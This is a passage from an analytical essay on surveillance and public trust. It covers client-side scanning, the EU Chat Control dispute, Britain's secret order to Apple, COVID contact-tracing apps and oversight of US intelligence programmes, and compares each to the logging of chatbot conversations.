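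Apple postponed the scanner in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud photos and backups. Two years later, a woman whose childhood abuse images had circulated online sued Apple for dropping the scanner. Like OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Apple faced complaints about both its plans to monitor users and its failure to do so.

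### The argument against scanning on the device

Two months after Apple's announcement, Abelson and thirteen colleagues, most of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, published *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which addresses the claim that client-side scanning leaves encryption intact. They accept that messages would still travel encrypted, but argue that people use encryption to control who learns what they have written, and a scanner that reports to someone else takes that control away. Police usually need a reason to tap a suspect's phone, whereas the scanner checks everyone in advance.

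Users cannot tell what the hashes on the list represent. The same software could find a banned leaflet as easily as an abuse image, and only policy would limit it to abuse. A secret court order, a dishonest employee or a hacker could change the list without users noticing. A system that looks for new images or grooming (an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes) needs an AI classifier, which makes more mistakes than matching against a list.

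A scanner on the phone is also easier to evade than one on a company's servers, because offenders can study it. They can alter an abuse image until the scanner no longer flags it, or swamp reviewers with harmless images that it does flag. Publishing the software would let honest users check what it does, but it would also make evasion easier. This part of the argument seems weaker if many offenders are careless. A scanner could miss every competent offender and still find many careless ones, although those wouldn't necessarily be the most dangerous.

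### The EU's "Chat Control" regulation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which a court or an independent authority could order an online service to search its users' messages for known and new images of child abuse and for grooming. Encrypted services were not exempt, and in practice they would have had to scan messages on users' devices. Critics called the plan "Chat Control".

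The EU's data protection authorities objected that the searches could amount to general monitoring of people who were not under suspicion. Hundreds of scientists raised the technical problems described in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. The technology industry objected more selectively. ACT, an association of app developers, asks the EU in *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026) to leave end-to-end encryption alone, but also to restore a clear legal basis for companies to scan voluntarily. Polls of the public gave opposite results depending on who had commissioned them.

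In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that authorities should order searches only as a last resort, with a judge's approval and a time limit, and should leave encrypted messages alone. It would accept compulsory searches if they targeted specific people. The member states dropped compulsory scanning in November 2025 and now want permanent rules that let companies choose whether to scan messages. Users would have no say in whether their messages are scanned. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community.

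An EU privacy law began to cover messaging services in December 2020, which made companies' voluntary scanning of messages legally doubtful. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026, but negotiators failed to agree on another extension. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern about this failure. The day after the exemption lapsed, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Their decision undercuts the claim of an "unprecedented" blind spot made in EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement by the Parliament's centre-right group. It also suggests that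 legal limits on scanning have little effect if large companies expect no penalty for ignoring them.

In July 2026 the EU restored the exemption until 3 April 2028, this time excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. The new text, the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), says companies should use the least intrusive technology available, publish their error rates every year and delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months. The exemption began as a stopgap in 2021 and will have lasted nearly seven years, apart from an interruption of a few months.

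By early December 2026, the protection for encrypted messages was in doubt again. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the Irish government, which chairs the member states' talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection from the permanent rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December but still disagree on the main points. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules will stay in force.

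### The British order to Apple

When a user turns on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most of their iCloud data exist only on their devices, so Apple can't read that data even under a court order. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to supply users' data in readable form. This first order, a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, reportedly applied to users worldwide. Officials would still need separate authority to obtain anyone's data, but Apple would have to hold keys for everyone so that it could open the accounts of a few, which is the danger *Keys Under Doormats* describes.

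Apple responded that month by withdrawing the setting from new British users. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks this effectively complied with the order. People who already had the setting will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple has not set a deadline. Apple also challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, as did the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), also by the anoni.net community, Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate its security features, and whether the order intrudes on people's rights more than its aim requires.

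American politicians objected too, mainly on behalf of American users. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, believed to cover only British users. Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

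British ministers would neither confirm nor deny any of this. The tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) cites a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice-president and attorney general. British voters were not supposed to know that the order existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that it did, rejecting the argument that confirmation would harm national security. The government had produced no assessment showing any damage from the tribunal's earlier disclosures in April 2025, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). The order's contents are still secret, and the tribunal will probably consider in the first half of 2027 whether the order is lawful.

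The government says that "democratically elected governments and independent judges", not technology companies, should make these decisions. The argument has some merit, since Parliament passed the 2016 Act and Apple is unelected. But voters cannot hold ministers to account for an order that ministers will not admit exists, so the secrecy weakened this argument. The order does not seem to have angered many ordinary Britons. Advanced Data Protection is off by default, and probably few of them had ever used it.

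### The reply from police, child-protection groups and GCHQ

When Facebook suspended scanning of private messages in the EU in December 2020 because of legal doubts, reports to NCMEC about abuse in the EU fell by 58 per cent within 18 weeks. Abuse is unlikely to have fallen nearly as much. Child-protection groups therefore argue that critics who count the risks of scanning overlook the children who would not be found without it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

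The German federal police found that nearly half of the roughly 200,000 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law, which is a reason for caution. This doesn't contradict the charities, because scanning can uncover crimes that police would otherwise miss and also send large numbers of innocent people's messages to strangers. Known images probably account for a smaller share of the mistakes than new images and text do.

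British officials also point out that a judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, parcels or car, and ask why the online world should be different. The comparison works well for a search of one person's data but less well for an order to redesign a product, because the law does not require builders to keep a key to every house they build.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gave a more detailed reply in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). They accepted that police could not expect access to encrypted data in every case, that access should be targeted, and that the public should be told in general terms how it works. They also argued that access did not require a store of decryption keys. A messaging company controls the list of people in a group chat, so it could silently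 add a police officer to a suspect's conversation. The phones would then encrypt each message for the officer too, and the encryption would not change. Levy and Robinson compared this to the old practice of clipping wires to a suspect's telephone line.

Levy and Robinson's proposal addresses much of the argument in *Keys Under Doormats*, because there is no master key to steal and police would listen to one conversation at a time. But the app would have to hide the extra listener from users. In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts replied that users could then no longer trust any app to tell them who was in a conversation, and that hackers who broke into a company's servers could exploit the same function. Levy and Robinson had written that access should not fundamentally change the trust between a service and its users, and it is hard to see how a hidden participant meets that condition.

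In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson defended client-side scanning, saying they had found no reason why it could not be safe in many situations. For example, child-protection groups in several countries could jointly vouch for the list of images the scanner looks for. They also separated different harms, such as grooming and the trade in known images, because each may need a different tool. Separating the harms makes a proportionality test much easier to apply than treating the issue as a general contest between privacy and safety. It does not remove the worry that a later government will change the rules once the scanner is on everyone's phone.

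### Comparison with monitoring of AI

Critics of these plans objected to putting a monitoring capability into products that everybody uses, whether or not the law required it. Compute monitoring hardly affects ordinary people, so a mass campaign against it is unlikely, but conversation logging covers everyone who uses the service. The law generally doesn't require such logging, but the EU dispute suggests that people object to being scanned even when the company does it voluntarily.

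Secrecy helped the opposition. Outsiders could not inspect Clipper's encryption method or read Apple's list, and much of what the public knows about the EU talks comes from leaks. The American chip rules are public, but a buyer in Malaysia cannot easily check what data a location-tracking program sends back. Chatbot companies also reveal little about how they select chats for review. OpenAI's old rule on police referrals became a public issue only after people had died, and the British order became one through a leak to a newspaper.

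Blaze and the researchers who studied Apple's hashes could also test a specific technical claim and publish the result. Researchers could test location checks on chips in the same way. If one of them made a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, the case for those checks would suffer as Clipper's did. Critics of conversation logging have much less to test, because the big chatbot companies openly reserve the right to read chats and publish little about how often their classifiers are wrong. Critics can say there are too many false flags, but they can rarely demonstrate it from outside. The British government published no technical claim that opponents of its order could refute, so they had to fight the order in court.

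Companies also had commercial reasons to oppose weakening encryption. Apple markets its products as private, and American computer companies feared that Clipper would drive away foreign customers. Chipmakers have the same fear about tracking of their chips, although Nvidia has now adopted it for some customers. AI companies have little commercial reason to oppose their own logging, which helps them improve products and defend themselves in lawsuits. They resist demands from outsiders, as OpenAI has done with the newspapers seeking chat logs and the privacy commissioner seeking documents. Unlike Apple's British customers, users who want less logging therefore cannot count on a rich company to take their side.

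All these disputes involved a capability that someone could redirect to a new target. A chip registry carries fairly little of this risk, because a list of owners and addresses has few other uses. Software on the chip is riskier, since an update could turn a location check into a report on workloads. Lu compares compulsory access to customers' encrypted data to a backdoor. Chat classifiers may be the easiest to redirect. If someone rewrites its instructions, an AI classifier that looks for plans to build a bomb can look for plans to join a strike, and if the company has kept the logs, it can search years of old conversations too.

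### When the provider can already read the chats

The technical arguments against weakening encryption mostly depend on a premise that generally does not hold for chatbots. Abelson and colleagues object that access would break a protection users already have, but most chatbot users have no such protection, because the provider already receives their prompts in readable form. A law requiring OpenAI to scan for bomb-making would not create a new security hole, so cryptographers could not defeat it by showing that it makes everyone's data less secure. The danger of keeping secrets in a central store still applies, but it already exists without any new law.

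Opponents of conversation logging therefore have to rely on arguments about necessity, consent and who should see what. These are good arguments, but less decisive than showing that the system doesn't work. It may also be harder to get people to demand a protection they have never had than to defend one they are about to lose. In Britain, most people seem not to have noticed even the loss of a protection.

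Some companies are beginning to offer AI services whose conversations they say they can't read. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run models on sealed servers, much like the confidential computing that cloud companies sell. If chatbots generally worked this way, a government that wanted their conversations checked would have to forbid the design or require a classifier inside the sealed server. Companies that sell private AI would have the same commercial reason to resist either measure as Apple has today. A classifier inside the server would raise most of the objections in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, except that offenders would find it harder to study than one on their own phones. For people who run a downloaded model at home, the scanner would have to be on their own computer, and those objections would apply in full.

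## Contact-tracing apps as a test of public trust

In 2020 governments asked hundreds of millions of people to install apps that recorded who they had been near and warned them if one of those people had COVID-19. Researchers measured what people said they would accept, how many then used the apps, and how far the apps reduced infections. Few other monitoring schemes have been studied in all three ways. In Singapore and Germany, the police obtained data that people had supplied for public health.

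### Central and decentralised matching

Most of the apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in a smartphone. Each phone broadcast a random-looking code, changed it every few minutes so that nobody could use it to follow the phone, and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. The designs differed in what happened when a user tested positive.

In a central system, the infected user uploads the stored codes to a health authority, whose server matches them to users. In Singapore's TraceTogether, which worked this way, tracers at the health ministry used the uploaded data to find and quarantine close contacts, as the minister in charge explained in Balakrishnan (2020), *TraceTogether Programme*. Users registered a phone number and, from mid-2020, a national identity number, so the authority learned whom an infected person had met. It received nothing from the phones of people who never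 tested positive, but those people still appeared in its records if they had been near someone who did.

In a decentralised system, which Apple and Google built into their phones' software in 2020, the matching happens on each phone. The phone makes a new secret key *k* every day and computes its codes from it:

code = *f*(*k*, *t*)

Here *t* is the number of the current ten-minute interval. A day has 144 intervals, so 14 daily keys are enough to reproduce two weeks of codes (14 × 144 = 2,016). Infected users who agree to warn others upload their keys. Every other phone downloads the keys, recomputes the codes and checks whether it has received any of them. The authority learns that a user is infected, which it usually knows already from the test, but it doesn't learn whom that user met.

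Central matching gives human tracers names to call and helps researchers study how the disease spreads, but a thief or a police officer could also use the records. Decentralised matching reveals less, but its keys are public, so someone who noted when and where they received each code could sometimes work out which neighbour was infected.

### What people said and what they installed

*Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted between 20 March and 10 April 2020, before any of those countries had an app. About 75 per cent said they would definitely or probably install one, and 68 per cent said they would keep it if phone companies installed it automatically.

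Far fewer people used the apps. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports about 13.5 million active users in December 2020, or 29 per cent of people aged 16 and over. Depending on the month, between 12 and 29 per cent of active users had Bluetooth tracing switched off. By January 2021, Germany's app had about 25 million downloads, equal to 30 per cent of the population, and Italy's had about 10 million, equal to one person in six. France's first app had only about 2.6 million downloads after four months, equal to 4 per cent. Downloads overstate use, since many people delete an app or never open it. The United States never had a national app.

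Part of the gap comes from how the survey was done. Of the 10,308 people who agreed to take part, only 6,166 passed a comprehension check and started the main questions, so the sample left out many who found the idea confusing or dull. The British description also told respondents that the app "might even stop" the epidemic if enough people used it. *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing* reports a French survey, with a different question, in which 19 per cent supported such an app and 50 per cent were reluctant.

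Old phones explain some of the remaining shortfall in uptake. Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 3,276 adults in the week Germany's app came out. They estimated that 81 per cent of people could install it and 35 per cent were both able and willing, so only about 43 per cent of those with a suitable phone were willing. Two or three months earlier, at least 68 per cent of Altmann and colleagues' German respondents had said they were willing. The samples differ, but enthusiasm had probably also faded as the first wave passed.

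People who trusted their government completely were 26 percentage points more likely to say they would install the app than people who did not trust it at all. The most common worry, mentioned by 42 per cent, was that the government would use the app for surveillance after the epidemic. Support hardly varied with the local death rate, although Alsan and colleagues found that fear made people more willing to give up rights.

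### Experiments on the apps' features

Privacy experts mostly preferred decentralised matching, but the British public did not clearly agree. In *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, Horvath, Banducci and James (2020) asked 1,504 people in May 2020 to make five choices, each between two invented apps. People chose a central app run by the National Health Service (NHS) in 56 per cent of the comparisons in which it appeared, a decentralised app in 48 per cent, and a central app run by the government in 46 per cent. Naming the NHS instead of the government as the operator therefore raised support for a central app by ten percentage points. Half the sample first read a warning about data breaches, but this did not change which system people preferred.

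These figures exaggerate the NHS app's lead over the decentralised one. Two-thirds of the pairs contained two centralised apps, so many of the NHS app's wins came against the unpopular government version. Respondents also had to pick one app from each pair, so a person who would have refused both still counts as choosing one. The safer conclusion is that a trusted operator could make up for a less private design, not that people wanted that design.

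American results conflict. *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* used a similar experiment and found that respondents preferred decentralised storage. A smaller survey found that most people preferred a central app that showed where infected users had recently been, probably because they could use that information themselves.

Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020) varied more features in *Apps Against the Spread*. Between June and August 2020, they showed ten invented apps to about 1,000 people in each of Germany, the United States and China, and asked how likely they were to use each one. The table gives the effect of some features on willingness to use an app. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

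| Feature of the app | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces contacts, rather than giving information | +0.38* | +0.42* | +0.09 |
| Collects data that identify the user | −0.30* | −0.16* | +0.10* |
| Sends data to the police, rather than an unnamed recipient | −0.32* | −0.26* | +0.06 |
| Sends data to private companies | −0.29* | −0.17* | −0.17* |
| Sends data to health authorities | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
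| Sometimes gives false results when tracing contacts | −0.19* | −0.20* | −0.09 |

In the standard form of the statistical model, the numbers are changes in the log odds of a more favourable answer. For a German with an even chance of answering favourably, sending the data to the police would lower that chance to about 42 per cent. This effect is moderate, similar in size to the gain from having the app trace contacts at all.

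Naming health authorities as the data's recipient did almost nothing to increase acceptance of contact-tracing apps, perhaps because people had already assumed health authorities would receive it. In Tran and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT users, by contrast, who received the data had no detectable effect. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation. People know roughly who should receive news of an infection but may have no settled idea of who should receive a chatbot conversation.

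In a survey by Utz and colleagues, around 80 per cent of Chinese respondents were likely to use a contact-tracing app, compared with 37 per cent of Germans and 32 per cent of Americans. Many Chinese respondents already used health-code apps, which local governments required. When asked about the drawbacks of contact-tracing apps, 174 Germans and one person in China mentioned surveillance. People in China may care less about surveillance, but they may also be less willing to criticise the government in a survey.

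### England drops its central app

The NHS began with an app that matched contacts centrally and tried it on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. As with TraceTogether, iPhones stopped Bluetooth scanning when the app was in the background, so it detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones, compared with about three-quarters of Android phones. Apple and Google allowed reliable background scanning only for apps that matched contacts on each phone.

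On 18 June the government gave up its own design. It announced in *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* that trials had found problems with both systems and that the next app would combine work on the two. The app released in September used Apple and Google's system. An NHS information pack told users that nobody could use the app to identify them, track them or check whether they were isolating, and that the police could not use it. Users had more reason to believe this than they would have had to believe a ministerial promise, because the government had no list of contacts for the police to request.

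Privacy campaigners had asked for this outcome, but the two phone companies largely decided it. In April 2021 they also blocked an update that would have let infected users upload a list of the places they had visited. The companies protected users from function creep, but they overruled an elected government on a question of public health, and voters could not remove them for it. No survey seems to have measured whether the switch increased trust, and the central app never launched nationally, so there is no national comparison.

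### TraceTogether and the police

In June 2020 Balakrishnan told Singapore's parliament that TraceTogether data was "only used for contact tracing". Use was voluntary at first, but in October the government announced that people would have to check in with TraceTogether to enter public places such as shops, restaurants and hospitals. By early January 2021, 78 per cent of residents had the app or a token, a small device that did the same job.

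On 4 January a junior home affairs minister disclosed in Tan (2021), *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand any data for a criminal investigation. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021), the minister admitted that he "had not thought of" the code when he made his earlier statement. He argued that the police could already get phone and bank records, and that no kind of data should be out of their reach when lives were at stake. Many people would accept that argument, but they needed to hear it before they joined. The government also edited its June factsheet on the programme, as a note in MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020) records. (MDDI is Singapore's digital ministry.)

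In February, parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug offences that carry the death penalty. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison or both. The government took the bill through its remaining stages in a day. Fan (2021) reports in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* that Leong Mun Wai, an opposition politician, said that "trust was broken" and asked the government to keep its original promise. The law gave users more protection than they had in 2020, when the police could demand the data for any crime, but less than the minister had told them they had.

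The disclosure did little harm to enrolment. The news site Mothership (2021) reported that in the following month 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined. Balakrishnan (2021) reported in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that by the end of April, 92 per cent of people over the age of six had joined and 1,155 had asked to leave. The minister inferred that Singaporeans trusted the system and the police.

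That inference is weak, because people needed TraceTogether for everyday life, or expected to need it soon. They could also stay enrolled but leave the token at home or switch off Bluetooth. Some users told the news site *Today* that they would use it less, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021).

For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 4,097 patients and carers at a large Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. They asked about people's main concerns and scored the answers by adding up values for positive and negative words. The average score was lowest in January 2021, after the news about the police, while the share using TraceTogether kept rising. Counting words is a crude way to measure opinion, and hospital visitors may not be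 typical. Still, the results suggest enrolment was a poor guide to how people felt.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, surveyed 674 users twice and found that those who trusted the government more at the start had fewer privacy concerns later. They also interviewed 12 users and found that worries about the data being used for other purposes were linked mainly to how open users thought the government was.

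According to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the police asked for TraceTogether data only once, to investigate a murder in May 2020. The government later shut the system down and said it had deleted the contact-tracing data by 1 February 2024, except for the murder file, which the police will keep indefinitely (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024)). It kept its promise to end the programme, nearly four years after the launch. The same party has ruled Singapore since 1959, so TraceTogether never passed to a new government.

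### Luca and the restaurant in Mainz

Germany's official app used Apple and Google's system, but many restaurants and bars used Luca, a privately made app for recording visits. Guests scanned a code at the door, and Luca stored their encrypted name, address, phone number and length of stay. If a guest tested positive, the venue and the local health department could together unlock the list for that period. German law forbade using these lists for anything except contact tracing.

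On 29 November 2021 a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and he died some days later. At the request of police looking for witnesses, the health department simulated an infection at the restaurant to get the guest list, and the police contacted 21 people, according to *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022). Prosecutors later apologised to them, according to *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (IAPP, 2022).

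Luca's encryption worked as designed, but it provided no way to check whether the infection was real. Both the technical and legal barriers depended on officials refusing an improper request. 9to5Mac pointed out that the police could not have done the same with the official app, because it does not track locations.

Politicians warned that the case would help protest groups that opposed all pandemic rules, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). No one seems to have measured the scandal's effect on trust or Luca use. Several German states dropped the app in the following months, but they were also giving up routine tracing of restaurant guests, so the scandal may not have been the main reason.

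Function creep often begins with a case in which refusing to hand over the data would look unreasonable. The police in Mainz were investigating a death, an aim few people would object to, and the newspapers that obtained ChatGPT logs in their copyright case also had a legitimate aim.

### Whether the benefit earned support

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated how many cases the app prevented in England and Wales between its launch on 24 September 2020 and the end of that year. The app notified about 1.7 million people in that period that they had been near someone infected, and about 102,000 of them (6 per cent) later reported a positive test. Wymant and colleagues modelled how many infections these people would have caused, directly and through others, if the app had not told them to stay at home. They assumed that this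 instruction prevented 61 per cent of onward infections, and estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000.

Their second method compared neighbouring areas with similar infection rates before the launch. Areas had about 2.3 per cent fewer cases for each extra percentage point of people using the app. This gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted, with a range from 317,000 to 914,000. The estimate could be too high, because careful people may be more likely both to install an app and to wear masks. The first estimate could be too low if merely having the app made people keep their distance. Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two. For comparison, England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in those months.

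Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Both research teams included staff of Zühlke, the engineering firm that helped build the app, but they published their methods and wide ranges of uncertainty. Even by the low estimates, an app with no central record of contacts saved more than a thousand lives, which is strong evidence that monitoring can protect privacy and still be useful.

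Wymant and colleagues published their results in May 2021, but public support did not clearly follow. The number of active users rose to 18 million by early July, but Kendall and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a rule that people had to give their details when entering some venues, which the app made easy. In June and July the app sent so many notifications that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". By late September the number of active users had fallen to 14.6 million, and the number with tracing switched on had fallen by 24 per cent from its peak, to 10.6 million.

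Bad publicity may have caused this fall, but so may vaccination and the end of most restrictions. The notifications could plausibly have driven people away, because a person who avoided infection when a stranger stayed at home never knew it, while the stranger lost up to ten days of work or school. For every person who reported a positive test after a notification in 2020, almost sixteen others were notified but did not report one. Researchers could have shown the estimate of lives saved to a random half of users and checked whether they kept the app longer, but no one seems to have tried this.

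The ratio of sixteen to one is worse than the eleven harmless people for each dangerous one in the earlier example of chatbot referrals to the police. People may have put up with it because only they saw the warning and, in England, they had no legal duty to obey the app. A police referral means that strangers have read the person's words, and an officer may come to the door.

### Why the apps were an easier case

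Outside China and Singapore, people could mostly refuse a contact-tracing app and carry on with their lives. Low uptake is therefore good evidence of reluctance, and the 13.5 million British users are better evidence that people accept monitoring than the billion people who use chatbots. Most chatbot companies don't let users refuse conversation logging as easily, and people can't opt out of identity checks without losing something they want.

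The danger of the pandemic was also easy to see. Governments published death counts every day, most people knew somebody who had been ill, and a warning could help both the user who received it and others. There is no daily death count for AI-assisted attacks with pathogens, and users gain nothing directly when a company reads their chats. If only about a third of Germans were able and willing to use a contact-tracing app during a pandemic, appeals to a danger that people have not experienced will probably persuade fewer, at least where refusing is easy.

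Finally, the emergency ended, which gave Singapore a reason to delete its data and critics a date by which to demand it. Nobody can say when the risk of AI misuse will be over. A government that promised to delete chat logs or identity records would have to pick an arbitrary date and then resist the argument that the danger had grown since.

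## Courts, inspectors and watchdogs that oversee surveillance

The safety of the guest list in Mainz depended on the conduct of the health officials who could unlock it. Oversight is meant to ensure that people don't have to rely on the good conduct of whoever holds their data. It can come from a court, an inspector or an independent board, and its value depends on what these bodies are allowed to see and who can dismiss them.

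### Five stages of oversight

Oversight starts with a public law that states who may monitor whom and why. Without one, voters don't know what to object to, and judges have no standard to apply. A published law is little better if the government gives it a secret meaning that no ordinary reader would guess.

Prior authorisation requires someone outside the agency to approve monitoring before it begins. Without it, the agency judges its own suspicions, and any correction comes after the intrusion.

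Somebody also has to inspect monitoring while it is going on, because even a judge who reviews an application carefully can't prevent staff from misusing the surveillance system afterwards. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general described a dozen cases of such misuse to a senator, including several in which staff had looked up partners or former partners.

People whom monitoring has wronged need a way to find out, complain, and have the data deleted or receive compensation. Secrecy can make this impossible. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages.

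Public reporting covers the surveillance system as a whole, including how many people it affects and how often it goes wrong. Without regular figures, the public has to rely on leaks for this information.

### The American phone-records programme

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, hears government requests for intelligence surveillance inside the United States. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because some would prove useful and nobody could say in advance which. The court renewed the programme more than 30 times, but did not write a full legal opinion justifying it until August 2013.

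The records were metadata, not content. Analysts could search for a number only if they had reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism, but could then look at contacts up to three steps away. If every phone had 75 new contacts, one search could reach

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been breaking the rule requiring grounds for suspicion. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 phone numbers used in a daily automatic check met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton found that the privacy rules had been broken so often that they had never worked properly. He required the court's approval for individual searches. The court lifted that restriction within months, and the public heard nothing about any of this.

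In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The programme had a law, a court, internal inspectors and briefings for Congress, but secrecy weakened all of them, because nobody who disagreed with the government's reading of "relevant" could argue against it in court.

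The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body with access to classified information, then examined the cases that officials cited as successes. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI could have found him in other ways. Three members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and two disagreed. The board's question of whether collecting the records had helped is much closer to a proportionality test than the court's question of whether the records were relevant.

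A federal appeals court found the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended bulk collection the following month. Under the reform, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them with a specific search term. Outside lawyers could also argue before the surveillance court in important cases. In 2017 the NSA still received 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. It later found that phone companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it stopped using the system. According to the Justice Department (2026), Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020.

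### Section 702 and a board with one member

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, covers the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad who use American services. The court reviews the government's procedures once a year and can then authorise a year of collection without approving individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025. Individual court orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people that year, by the Justice Department's count. Chatbot companies probably fall within the law's broad definition of a service provider, so intelligence agencies could demand a foreign target's stored chats.

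When a surveillance target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress passed stricter approval rules in April 2024, but much of the fall came earlier, while the FBI was tightening its own procedures under public criticism.

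The oversight board would normally judge whether those rules work. In January 2025 the White House asked its three Democratic members to resign. President Trump fired the two who did not, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009, ordered their reinstatement that May. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. It then took the case off its calendar to wait for a Supreme Court ruling on a similar dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In November 2026 James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*,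 was still urging judges to side with the dismissed members.

The board's staff nevertheless published a favourable report on Section 702 in April 2026. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports the staff's finding that more than 99.8 per cent of targeting followed the rules. If that rate applies to people, up to about 700 of the 349,823 targets were mistakes. The figure does not cover the FBI's searches for Americans, which the staff thought might now be too rare to catch some threats. PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists an article in which Williams urged Congress to renew the law. The staff may be right about all of this, but in 2026 nobody was left to disagree with them. The 2014 report was more persuasive because five people from both parties had argued over it, and two had put their disagreement in writing.

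The damage extends beyond the United States. In an interview published by Just Security, LeBlanc mentioned European concern about the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to America. That agreement relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

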